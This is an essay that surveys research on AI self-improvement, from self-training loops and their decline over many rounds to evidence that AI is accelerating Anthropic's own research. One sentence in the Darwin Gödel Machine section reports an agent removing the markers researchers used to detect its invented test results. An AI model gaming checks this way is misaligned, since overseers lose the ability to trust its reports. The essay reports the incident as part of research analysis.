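In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Yuda Song and colleagues distinguish producing an answer from checking it. Finding the two prime factors of 7,387 takes trial and error, but confirming that 83 × 89 = 7,387 takes one multiplication. Suppose a model solves 30% of problems and, when checking its own answers, accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. About 66% of the accepted answers are then right, and a model trained to imitate them should do better than 30%. If the model accepted right and wrong answers equally often, only 30% of the accepted answers would be right, and training on them would not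 help. The room for improvement therefore depends on how well the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Audrey Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a process it calls sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on answers that the model already rates highly. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and six different wrong answers 10% of the time each. The right answer is the most likely one, so if training makes the model always give its most likely answer, it will be right every time, without any new information from outside. Before training, a user could get the same result by asking many times and taking the most common answer, so training saves that computation.

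Sharpening can raise accuracy only to the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is already right. If that share is 55%, perfect sharpening gives a score of 55%. On the other 45%, the model becomes consistently wrong and no longer gives the right answers it occasionally gave before.

R-Zero depends mostly on sharpening, since it uses a vote to decide which answers count as correct. A system that runs code or checks proofs depends mostly on the gap between producing answers and checking them. In both accounts, the model starts with limited room for improvement, which training uses up unless the model also gets better at judging answers or gains more good but rare ones.

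### Whether training adds abilities

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in general, including runs in which people supply the problems, may only sharpen models, making them more reliable at what they could already do without teaching them anything new. To test this, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 8 attempts and a 99% chance in 256.

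Before training, a model might solve the first problem on a two-problem test 40% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it might solve the first 90% of the time and never solve the second. Its pass@1 would rise from 21% to 45%, but its pass@256 would fall from almost 100% to 50%. The model would be more useful to someone who asks once, although it could solve fewer problems.

Yang Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in real models in 2025. Models did better after RLVR when given one attempt at a problem, but the original models overtook them when given many. The researchers concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding lines of reasoning it could already produce. This agrees with another team's analysis of RLVR's linear dynamics, in which the steady direction of training contained nothing from problems that the original model never solved.

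One reply is that pass@k gives too much credit for luck when k is large. Answers in the AIME, a common test in this work, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 23% chance of getting a given question right at least once in 256 attempts. An untrained model that catches up at high k may do so partly by guessing, unless researchers also check its reasoning.

Another reply is that the runs were too short and the problems too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. They reported that it could solve some tasks that the original model failed on every attempt. AlphaProof's practice on variants of a hard problem shows how a model can make such gains in small steps.

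In short runs, most gains probably come from a model succeeding more reliably at tasks it can already sometimes do, since it has to succeed before it can earn a reward. The dispute is about whether many of these small gains can add up to abilities that were practically out of reach at the start. That depends on how long the training loop keeps improving the model.

### The record over many rounds

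In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six methods for 15 rounds each, all starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, a public model with 4 billion parameters. One was their own basic loop, without question selection or refinements to the reward. The others were STaR, R-Zero, R-Diverse, SPIN (which trains a model to tell its own answers from human ones) and Absolute Zero (which sets itself programming tasks and runs the code). The table compares these runs with shorter ones from other teams. Its column on outside information lists what each method is designed to take from elsewhere once self-training begins. The studies used different tests, so only scores from the same study are comparable.

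| Study | Method and model | Rounds | Outside information | Peak score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Bare loop, 4B | 15 | Correct answers | 43.0 (round 4) | 28.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | STaR, 4B | 15 | Questions and correct answers | 45.4 (round 9) | 36.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | SPIN, 4B | 15 | Human answers | 47.6 (round 7) | 37.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Absolute Zero, 4B | 15 | Results of running code | 48.3 (round 9) | 41.6 |
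| Wang and colleagues | R-Zero, 4B | 15 | None | 48.7 (round 9) | 44.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | R-Diverse, 4B | 15 | A separate coding model | 49.9 (round 8) | 45.5 |
| Li and colleagues | R-Zero, 4B | 5 | None | 49.1 (round 3) | 42.9 |
| Li and colleagues | R-Diverse, 4B | 5 | A separate coding model | 52.6 (round 5) | 52.6 |
| Kwan and colleagues | SCOPE, 8B | 3 | Wikipedia articles | 43.1 (round 3) | 43.1 |
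| Acikgoz and colleagues | Tool-R0, under 3B | 5 | A list of subject areas | Around round 3 | Level or slightly lower |
| Acikgoz and colleagues | Tool-R0, 3B | 5 | A list of subject areas | None reached | Still rising |

In every run of 15 rounds, accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell. The runs in which it was still rising at the end had lasted no more than five rounds. R-Diverse improved in all five rounds of its developers' test, but when Wang's team ran it for 15 rounds, its accuracy peaked in round 8 and then fell by more than four points.

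*Beyond Human Data* (Singh et al., 2023) describes ReST-EM, a method in which a model trains, in each round, on those of its own solutions that pass an automatic check. On programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds made the model worse.

Wang's team saw the same rise and fall in their bare loop when they used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which peaked in round 5, and when they replaced mathematics with programming, which peaked in round 6. The decline is therefore not limited to one model or subject.

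The bare loop had the steepest fall, even though it marked answers against correct ones, so mistaken answer keys can't explain the decline. Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by sampling eight solutions to each of 500 held-out problems:

| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Different correct methods per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
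| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

The model was using a narrower range of methods. The study interprets this as a form of sharpening, in which the training loop reinforces solutions the model is already likely to produce and drops correct but less likely ones. Sharpening would explain the fall in pass@8, but it doesn't fully explain the fall in pass@1, because a model that concentrates on correct solutions should become more reliable. Perhaps the remaining methods worked better on the model's own questions than on the held-out ones, but the study did not test this.

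These figures have some problems. The paper says the bare loop's decline began in round 9, but its measurements show a drop of nearly five points by round 8. It calls the bare loop R-Zero in one place, although the real R-Zero run in its appendix peaked five rounds later. It also gives the untrained model a score of 68% on MATH, the same collection of problems, which is far above any score in these runs. Stricter marking might account for some of the difference, but the paper doesn't explain it. The shape of the curves is more reliable than the scores themselves, and the other studies provide stronger evidence that the early rounds improved the model at all.

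### Why the studies disagree about R-Zero

Li and colleagues found that R-Zero peaked in round 3 and was almost back at its starting score of 42.6 by round 5. Wang and colleagues, using the same starting model, found that it peaked in round 9. One likely reason is that the amount of training in a round varies between studies. In Li's experiments, a round of R-Diverse consisted of 5 training steps for the challenger and 15 for the solver. Wang's team trained for one pass through the data produced in each round. Nine rounds in one study may therefore involve much less training than nine rounds in another, so the number of rounds a method lasts is hard to interpret without the number of steps.

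The studies agree more about what goes wrong. R-Zero penalises questions that resemble others in the same batch, but it keeps no record of earlier rounds, so the challenger can repeat old questions without losing reward. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether new questions were equivalent to earlier ones, and found that the share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% over R-Zero's run. Questions that looked different could also require the same steps. For example, a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits is solved the same way as one about cars and their wheels.

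R-Diverse deals with both problems. A coding model turns each question into a short program that would solve it, replacing names such as "rabbits" with neutral variables. The challenger loses reward if this program resembles those of earlier questions, including questions from past rounds. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training set. These changes lowered the share of repeats from 59% to 53%. The average score on seven mathematics tests reached 52.6 after five rounds, compared with R-Zero's best of 49.1. Without the penalty for resembling past rounds, the final score was 49.9.

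The questions also became harder. Li and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each round and had GPT-4o supply the answers. The original model got 47.5% of the first round's questions right and 39% of the fifth round's, while the final solver got 60.5% and 50.5%. Each solver scored close to 50% on the questions written for it, as intended. A solver can therefore improve while its score on new questions stays near 50%, so measuring its progress requires a fixed test.

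### Learnable information gain

Wang and colleagues propose a way to tell when a loop is running out of material. They call it learnable information gain, and it measures how much harder a round's data is to predict than the previous round's. After each round they train a small language model, with 160 million parameters, on the questions and answers from that round. They then calculate

gain = (average surprisal of the new round's text) − (average surprisal of the old round's text)

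using the small model's probabilities for both. Suppose the small model averages 1.5 bits per token on the old text and 1.8 on the new. The gain is 0.3 bits, and the new round contains patterns that the old one lacked. If it averages 1.5 on both, the gain is zero.

In the bare loop, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. In all six methods, it fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before the peak. This order makes sense because the gain is measured on the data a model is about to train on, while accuracy reflects the training it has already had. When the new questions first resemble the old ones, the model may still benefit from more practice on them, but continued training on them lowers its accuracy.

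If the small model has learned the old data perfectly, the gain is equal to

D(new‖old) + H(new) − H(old)

where D is the mismatch between the two rounds' data and H is the unpredictability of each. This formula reveals a weakness. Suppose half the old questions are algebra and half are geometry, and the new round is 90% algebra. The mix has changed a great deal, which makes D 0.53 bits, but it has also become more predictable by the same amount, so the gain is exactly zero. If the next round is 99% algebra, the gain is negative. The measure therefore gives a suitable warning when a loop narrows.

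The measure does not detect when a loop is repeating earlier material. If the questions alternate between 90% algebra in one round and 90% geometry in the next, the gain is about 2.5 bits every time, although nothing new has appeared since the second round. R-Zero returns to old questions, so this could happen in practice. Random text would also produce a high gain, so a high gain does not show that the data is learnable. Epiplexity separates structure from noise, which makes it a closer measure of what can be learned, but it is harder to calculate.

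The measure works fairly well as a stopping rule. Wang and colleagues stopped each of the six runs once the gain had stayed below the threshold for two rounds. The average score was 46.3, compared with 39.0 after all 15 rounds and 47.2 at the best possible stopping points. Stopping when held-out accuracy no longer improved gave 47.0, so the new measure is mainly useful when there is no held-out test.

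They also built a training method, ATRI, that stops the loop in this way and gives more weight to unfamiliar examples. It averaged 53.6 on the seven mathematics tests, compared with 52.5 without the weighting, 51.3 without the stopping rule, and 50.2 without either. Most of the benefit came from ending self-training in time, which prevents a loss but doesn't produce sustained self-improvement.

### Three conditions for lasting progress

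Liu and colleagues argue that a self-improving model needs to keep producing data with more learnable structure than before. They argue that this requires roles of unequal difficulty, a model whose capacity grows, and information from outside. Their paper is mostly argument, with small experiments, but other teams' results are relevant to each condition.

The first condition is that setting a problem and checking an answer should be easier than solving the problem, so that a model can train itself to do something slightly beyond its present ability. The part that sets and checks the problems then has to improve too, or they will become too easy for the solver. Liu and colleagues cite a failure of this kind in Absolute Zero, whose task-setter tended to write trivial programs that return their input unchanged.

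*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the task-setter has to keep learning. It applies the loop to open-ended work such as summaries, plans and research questions, which have no single right answer. A challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task from it. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same article and writes criteria for marking the answer. The solver sees only the task, has to search for information, and earns a reward for each criterion it meets. With Qwen3-8B, the average score on eight outside tests rose from 37.7 to 39.7, 41.9 and 43.1 over three rounds. When the researchers froze the challenger after the first round, the solver gained only 0.8 points in the next two rounds instead of 3.4. Its average mark on the frozen challenger's tasks rose to 0.71, well above the target of 0.5, so the tasks had become too easy.

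*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect. Its models learned to use software tools, such as a flight-booking service. A generator invented a user's request, a menu of tools and the correct command, and the solver had to find the command. Over three rounds, the average score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on five outside tests rose from 24.9 to 47.8. With a frozen generator it still reached 41.7, almost three quarters of the full gain, so a fixed generator can improve a weak model substantially, although training the generator clearly helps.

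Tool-R0 also reports a final score of only 30.4 when the generator and solver shared their weights. This result conflicts with the design that Liu and colleagues prefer, in which one model plays every role and an improvement in any role benefits the others. Acikgoz and colleagues think the two roles pulled the weights in incompatible directions, because the generator was rewarded for inventive requests and the solver for exact commands.

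The second condition is growing capacity, because a model eventually needs more parameters or more computation per answer to absorb richer data. Tool-R0 offers some support, since its smaller models stopped improving around round 3 while the 3-billion-parameter model was still improving after five rounds. But the larger model also gained less, rising only from 44.0 to 48.5 in three rounds, which left it barely ahead of the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model. It may have kept improving for longer partly because it improved more slowly. None of these experiments enlarged a model during the run, so the condition is still untested in the form Liu and colleagues propose.

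The third condition, outside information, is based on the data processing inequality, which implies that a loop with no outside input can rearrange what the model knows about the world but can't add to it. After training on self-generated questions had stopped improving their model, Wang and colleagues gave it new questions from public mathematics collections. They chose ones that were unfamiliar to the model and similar to those it got wrong, and withheld the published solutions so that it had to answer the questions itself. With only the questions added, the average score rose from 53.6 to 55.7.

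A loop with a poor reward can get worse even when it receives outside information. Kwan and colleagues removed a check that each task was specific and based on its article. The challenger drifted towards generic tasks, and by round 3 the score had fallen to 37.4, slightly below where it began. In another run they removed a penalty for long answers. The frozen judge tended to give longer answers higher marks, so the solver's answers grew longer, and its score fell to 32.8. Both runs had kept pace with the full system through round 2, so two rounds would not have revealed either failure. SCOPE's own three rounds can't rule out a slower failure in the full system.

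The choice of model for writing the marking criteria affected the average score more than the choice of model for applying them. Replacing the grader with models of 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the score by at most 0.7 points. Using a 4-billion-parameter model to write the criteria lowered it by 2.8 points, because the criteria often left out the facts in the article, so any answer on the right topic could meet them.

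Liu and colleagues measured the learnable structure in three kinds of programming task: predicting a program's output, finding an input that gives a certain output, and writing a program from example inputs and outputs. The last kind contained much more structure than the others. As self-play continued, the amount of structure fluctuated sharply and did not grow. They caution that their measure of structure, epiplexity, is new and not yet widely validated.

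### Models that practise longer and longer sums

Arithmetic is the clearest exception to the pattern of early gains followed by decline. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee and colleagues (2025) taught a small model to add numbers of limited length. They then had it answer slightly longer sums, trained it on its own answers, and repeated the process with longer sums. Models of this kind usually fail on sums much longer than those they trained on, but this one could handle each small increase in length. It progressed from 10-digit to 100-digit addition with no apparent sign of levelling off. On some tasks, filtering out likely mistakes made the model improve faster from one round to the next.

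The filtering matters because errors can accumulate. If the model's accuracy fell by 1% of its current value with each additional digit, it would get only 40% of sums right after 90 more digits. Lee and colleagues discarded suspiciously short answers and compared the answers of several models. Neither check requires knowing the right answer.

Addition suits this method unusually well. The rule for carrying is the same in the hundredth column as in the tenth, so longer sums require no new method, and adding digits is an easy way to raise the difficulty. The researchers also decided when to move on to longer sums, a decision that R-Zero leaves to the challenger. In competition mathematics, nobody knows how to arrange problems so that each is only slightly harder than the last and requires almost nothing new. The experiment shows that a model can train on its own answers for many rounds without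 collapsing, provided that the next task is always close to what it can already do and its mistakes don't build up.

### Millidge's guess

Millidge guessed in 2022 that the gains from repeated self-training would generally shrink. SCOPE allows a direct check because Kwan and colleagues report every round for three models:

| Model | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2 | Gain in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
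| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 5.1 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

His multiplier k, the ratio of one gain to the previous one, is below 1 in five of the six comparisons. Some of the first gain may come from learning the search format rather than from better answers, which would make the early drop in gains look steeper than it is. Gains also slowed in R-Diverse, whose 4-billion-parameter model gained an average of 2.7 points per round in the first three rounds and about 1 point in each of the next two. The scores were still far below 100, so the slowdown probably wasn't caused by the test running out of difficult questions.

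Millidge correctly predicted that gains would shrink, but his model was too optimistic about these systems. With k between 0 and 1, the modelled score levels off, but in the 15-round runs the gains turned negative, and the bare loop lost 14 points from its peak. This result is closer to the objection that more updating need not mean more improvement, and the updates were harmful even when the answer key was correct. Millidge had allowed for clever ways around shrinking gains. Training on progressively longer sums is one, though in that domain people had arranged the difficulty in advance.

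These loops contain the feedback that makes improvement recursive. In SCOPE and Tool-R0, a challenger that learns alongside the solver produces better training data than a frozen one, so the solver improves more. In SCOPE, where the gain from each round is known, this feedback made the later gains larger than they would otherwise have been, but they still shrank by the third round.

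## AI systems that help to build their successors

In R-Zero and similar loops, each round updates the model's weights, but the training procedure stays as its developers designed it. Some of KataGo's late progress came from people changing its training procedure between runs. In a wider loop, AI systems take over part of this work, writing training code, preparing data and running experiments to build a better successor.

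### Three small loops with automatic scores

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, uses Gemini language models to improve programs. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. Thousands of proposals are typically enough for one problem. In one case, AlphaEvolve searched for a way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips, and Google adopted a rule from this search for training Gemini itself. The rule made the operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

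Speeding up the operation by 23% cut total training time by only about 1% because the operation was a small part of training. A 23% speed-up saves about 19% of an operation's time, so this one must have taken about 5% of the total. By Hoffmann's formula, 1% more computation would have lowered Chinchilla's loss by about 0.0004 nats. A later Gemini can power a later AlphaEvolve, so the improvements can lead to further improvements, but Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said each cycle takes months.

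Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine to rewrite the program that gives a language model tools for editing code. The language model stayed the same. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an earlier version of the program, chose a change based on its failures, and had that version make the change to its own code. The researchers kept every new version that could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent, because a poor version sometimes led to a good one. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, the best score rose from 20% to 50%.

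Fixing bugs and rewriting one's own code take similar skills, so better versions should also produce better successors. To test this, the researchers ran another search in which the original program wrote every change, and it reached 39%. By that comparison, self-modification accounts for 11 of the 30 percentage points gained. Luck affects which versions a search finds, so self-modification's true share could be quite different. One version also cheated when asked to stop inventing software test results, by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect invented results.

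In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, in which a coding agent edits the training script of a small language model, trains the model briefly, and keeps the edit if the loss on a fixed set of held-out text falls. In about two days, the agent tried around 700 changes and kept about 20. Some changes will look good by chance when hundreds are compared on the same text, so Karpathy tested the 20 on a larger model. They helped there too, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11%. The research was automated but not recursive, because the agent proposing the changes did not itself improve.

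### When feedback sustains itself

Millidge's multiplier described gains that all descend from a first one. AI companies also receive a steady supply of outside help, such as new chips and human ideas. Suppose this help adds 10 points to a model's ability in every round, and AI assistance adds k times the previous round's gain:

gain this round = 10 + k × gain last round

| Round | Gain with k = 0.5 | Gain with k = 1.1 |
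|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 21.0 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 33.1 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 46.4 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 61.1 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 159.4 |

With k at 0.5, progress settles at 20 points per round, twice what outside help alone would add. If that help stopped, the gains would halve every round. With k at 1.1, the gains would keep growing without any outside help.

When k is below 1, the feedback does not sustain itself, and the pace of research settles at the outside rate divided by 1 − k. A k of 0.8 therefore makes progress five times as fast as it would be without feedback, and a k of 0.9 makes it ten times as fast.

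A doubled pace is also ambiguous. If k is 0.5, the pace levels off at about double, whereas if k is 1.1, it passes double in the second round and keeps rising. Telling the two apart takes several measurements in a row and the assumption that k stays constant. But k could rise as AI systems take over more of the research, or fall as the easy discoveries run out.

### What Anthropic reports about its own research

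Much of the public evidence about a full-sized loop comes from Anthropic's reports about itself. According to *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

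Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless argues that eight times as much code implies that a researcher's total output more than doubled. His calculation uses standard economic models and assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI, though the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the exact question had been and how long people had spent on it. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and pointed out that such questions are hard to answer accurately. In METR's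 own randomised trial in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the trial shows that people can badly misjudge how AI affects their own productivity.

Speed gains from AI can also exceed gains in the value of the work. In another survey (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but estimated that the value of their work had increased by only 1.4 to 2 times.

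Anthropic has better evidence from a task with a fixed score. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. This is a large advance in the kind of work that autoresearch does, but code that can run 52 times faster must have started out very inefficient. Companies have already optimised their main training code, which is why AlphaEvolve's gain was only 1%.

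Choosing what to investigate is harder to score. Anthropic's researchers picked 129 moments when a colleague had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked models to suggest the next step from the same point. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred a November 2025 model's suggestion to the person's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points from sampling alone. Anthropic acknowledges that the test also favours the models, because it only used cases where the person's choice left room for improvement.

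In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents' advantage on the small version is therefore weak evidence of how much they could add to a commercial model.

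Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research Claude does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that the share Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The company used its own models to make these ratings. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, points out that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks but completed none autonomously.

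In September, Anthropic's position was that AI had not yet caused a sustained doubling of the company's progress. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and one company indicator that implied 1.97.

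### METR's assessment

METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. In its executive summary, quoted at length in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

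The public evidence is mainly an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had risen on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's figure is higher than the company's earlier estimate of 1.7 because it includes models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October.

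That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

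METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. The evidence for AI's share is weaker than the evidence that progress sped up. Interviews and surveys are consistent with this explanation, but they don't measure how much AI contributed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff estimated in informal polls on the company's chat system that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, and that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

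Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed about some of it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by arguing that the details could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR does not accept payment for such work, but it relies on the companies it assesses for access to their models and data.

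METR published a second report on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Other explanations for the same curve

Something other than AI assistance could have doubled Anthropic's pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a similar acceleration of about 90% to April 2024, when companies were turning to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain that acceleration.

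The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling on top of the first, the best models in the industry should now be improving at about four times the original rate, but they are not. Perhaps Anthropic only got the same benefit from reasoning training that OpenAI had gotten earlier.

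Another commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*. A jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the points quite well. A jump with no change in the rate of progress does not fit as well, so this reading still includes some acceleration.

Neither commenter had access to the redacted data, and there are so few public data points that several explanations fit them. But these explanations lead to different predictions. A new training method or a larger model should produce a single step up to a new, steady pace. Feedback with a constant k below 1 should do the same once it has settled. If k is above 1, Anthropic's pace should keep rising even without another change of method. The next few models will therefore be more informative than a finer analysis of the last few, provided the tests can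 still measure them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Two estimates of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of each channel through which better AI speeds up research. They combined these estimates and put the feedback below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration but rising. In a note for METR, two of the economists call these parameter values very loose and a first draft. They are least certain about how much an increase in a model's capabilities raises the rate of algorithmic progress, the link that matters most here. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

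Naam wrote before METR's assessment and is more sceptical. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He assumes that research will keep getting harder as it advances, and that no conceptual breakthrough will change this.

On a scale where the threshold is 1, Naam's estimate puts k at 0.1 to 0.2. In the small model, feedback of that strength makes progress only 11% to 25% faster. METR's figures imply stronger feedback. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI supplies 0.8 of a total pace of 2. That gives a k of 0.4, which is well below 1, though k would be higher if the pace is still rising. The comparison is rough because Naam and METR used different measures, but the gap is too large to be just a difference in wording.

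Naam's main evidence is OpenAI's account of its own research tasks. Between January and July 2026, its models completed without human help 86% of the shortest tasks, which would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. On METR's programming tests, Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on three-hour tasks. From general benchmark scores, Naam calculates that GPT-5.6 Sol should manage tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long as the 15-minute tasks in OpenAI's data.

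The comparison is uneven, as Naam says. Real requests are often vague, and a researcher may step in because the goal has changed or because helping is quicker than waiting. But it shows that benchmark scores overstate how long these systems can work alone. Autonomous research may therefore depend more on noticing errors than on making fewer of them. If each step of a project succeeds 86% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, a 20-step project succeeds only 5% of the time. If the system catches and repairs nine out of ten failures, the figure rises to 75%.

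### Losses in the loop

Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher, expects AI to become central to AI research without causing explosive progress. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop, gains that grow from one model to the next, and no loss of efficiency. He expects friction to prevent all three conditions from being met, making progress closer to linear than exponential.

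Automated research works best when it has a single number to improve, which is one source of friction. An agent can lower a test loss, as autoresearch does, but a model with a lower loss is not always more useful, and a company has to improve many abilities at once without damaging others. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from the last 1% to 3% of performance. He recalls that AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of models, caused excitement but never changed his job.

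Coordination also limits how much additional agents help. One researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, and perhaps 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 tasks every day. Agents built on the same model also tend to have the same ideas. Suppose there are 100 promising experiments and each agent picks one at random. A hundred agents would cover about 63 of them and 300 agents about 95, so tripling the number of agents increases coverage by only about half.

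Lambert also expects computation to stay scarce. Leaders must decide which projects get it, and he doubts that they will let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth unsupervised. Experiments also take time to run, even if an agent can write one in a minute.

He illustrates the general problem with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that becomes faster and s is how many times as fast it becomes. If AI does 80% of research work ten times as fast, the research as a whole becomes 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, the whole would be only 5 times as fast.

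The same formula gives the best reason to expect the loop to strengthen. The maximum speedup is 5 times when AI does 80% of the work, 20 times at 95%, and 100 times at 99%. Each additional percentage point of automation raises the limit by more than the last, so modest gains now could be followed by much larger ones later. But the formula assumes that the remaining work stays the same size, and waiting for experiments or reviewing large amounts of AI-written code could make it grow.

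Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It says Claude is already good at this work, so progress can speed up before AI develops good judgement about which problems matter. Models may also acquire that judgement, as they have acquired other skills they once lacked. Benjamin Todd, a forecaster quoted by thezvi, extrapolated from Anthropic's ratings and concluded that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This forecast is bold because the record is short and companies tend to automate the easiest tasks first.

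Lambert's objections are good reasons to expect that a speed-up in one task will produce a smaller speed-up in building the whole model, as with AlphaEvolve, but they do not establish that k will stay below 1. METR looked for limits on algorithms, computation, experiments and data, and saw no evidence that any of them would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Its analysis is not public.

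### Whether scarce data would slow the loop

Tom Reed's argument that much of the necessary data does not exist yet applies here too, because better training code does not supply that data. AI research also has little data from full-sized training runs, because a company can afford few of them. Small runs are cheap, but the weak-supervision experiment shows that results from small models do not always carry over to larger ones.

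Unlike a self-training loop with a fixed method, a research loop can reduce the amount of data it needs. Kim and colleagues found more data-efficient training methods by trying changes and measuring the loss, the kind of search that agents can now run.

This reply works best for research whose results a computer can score quickly. Naam, who expects superhuman AI in such fields, points out that even the best models need far more training data than people do and struggle to learn reliably from experience. If automated researchers overcame these weaknesses, the shortage of data would matter much less. Until then, the loop will probably run fastest on code and small experiments, and more slowly when it depends on expert knowledge, physical experiments or full-sized training runs.
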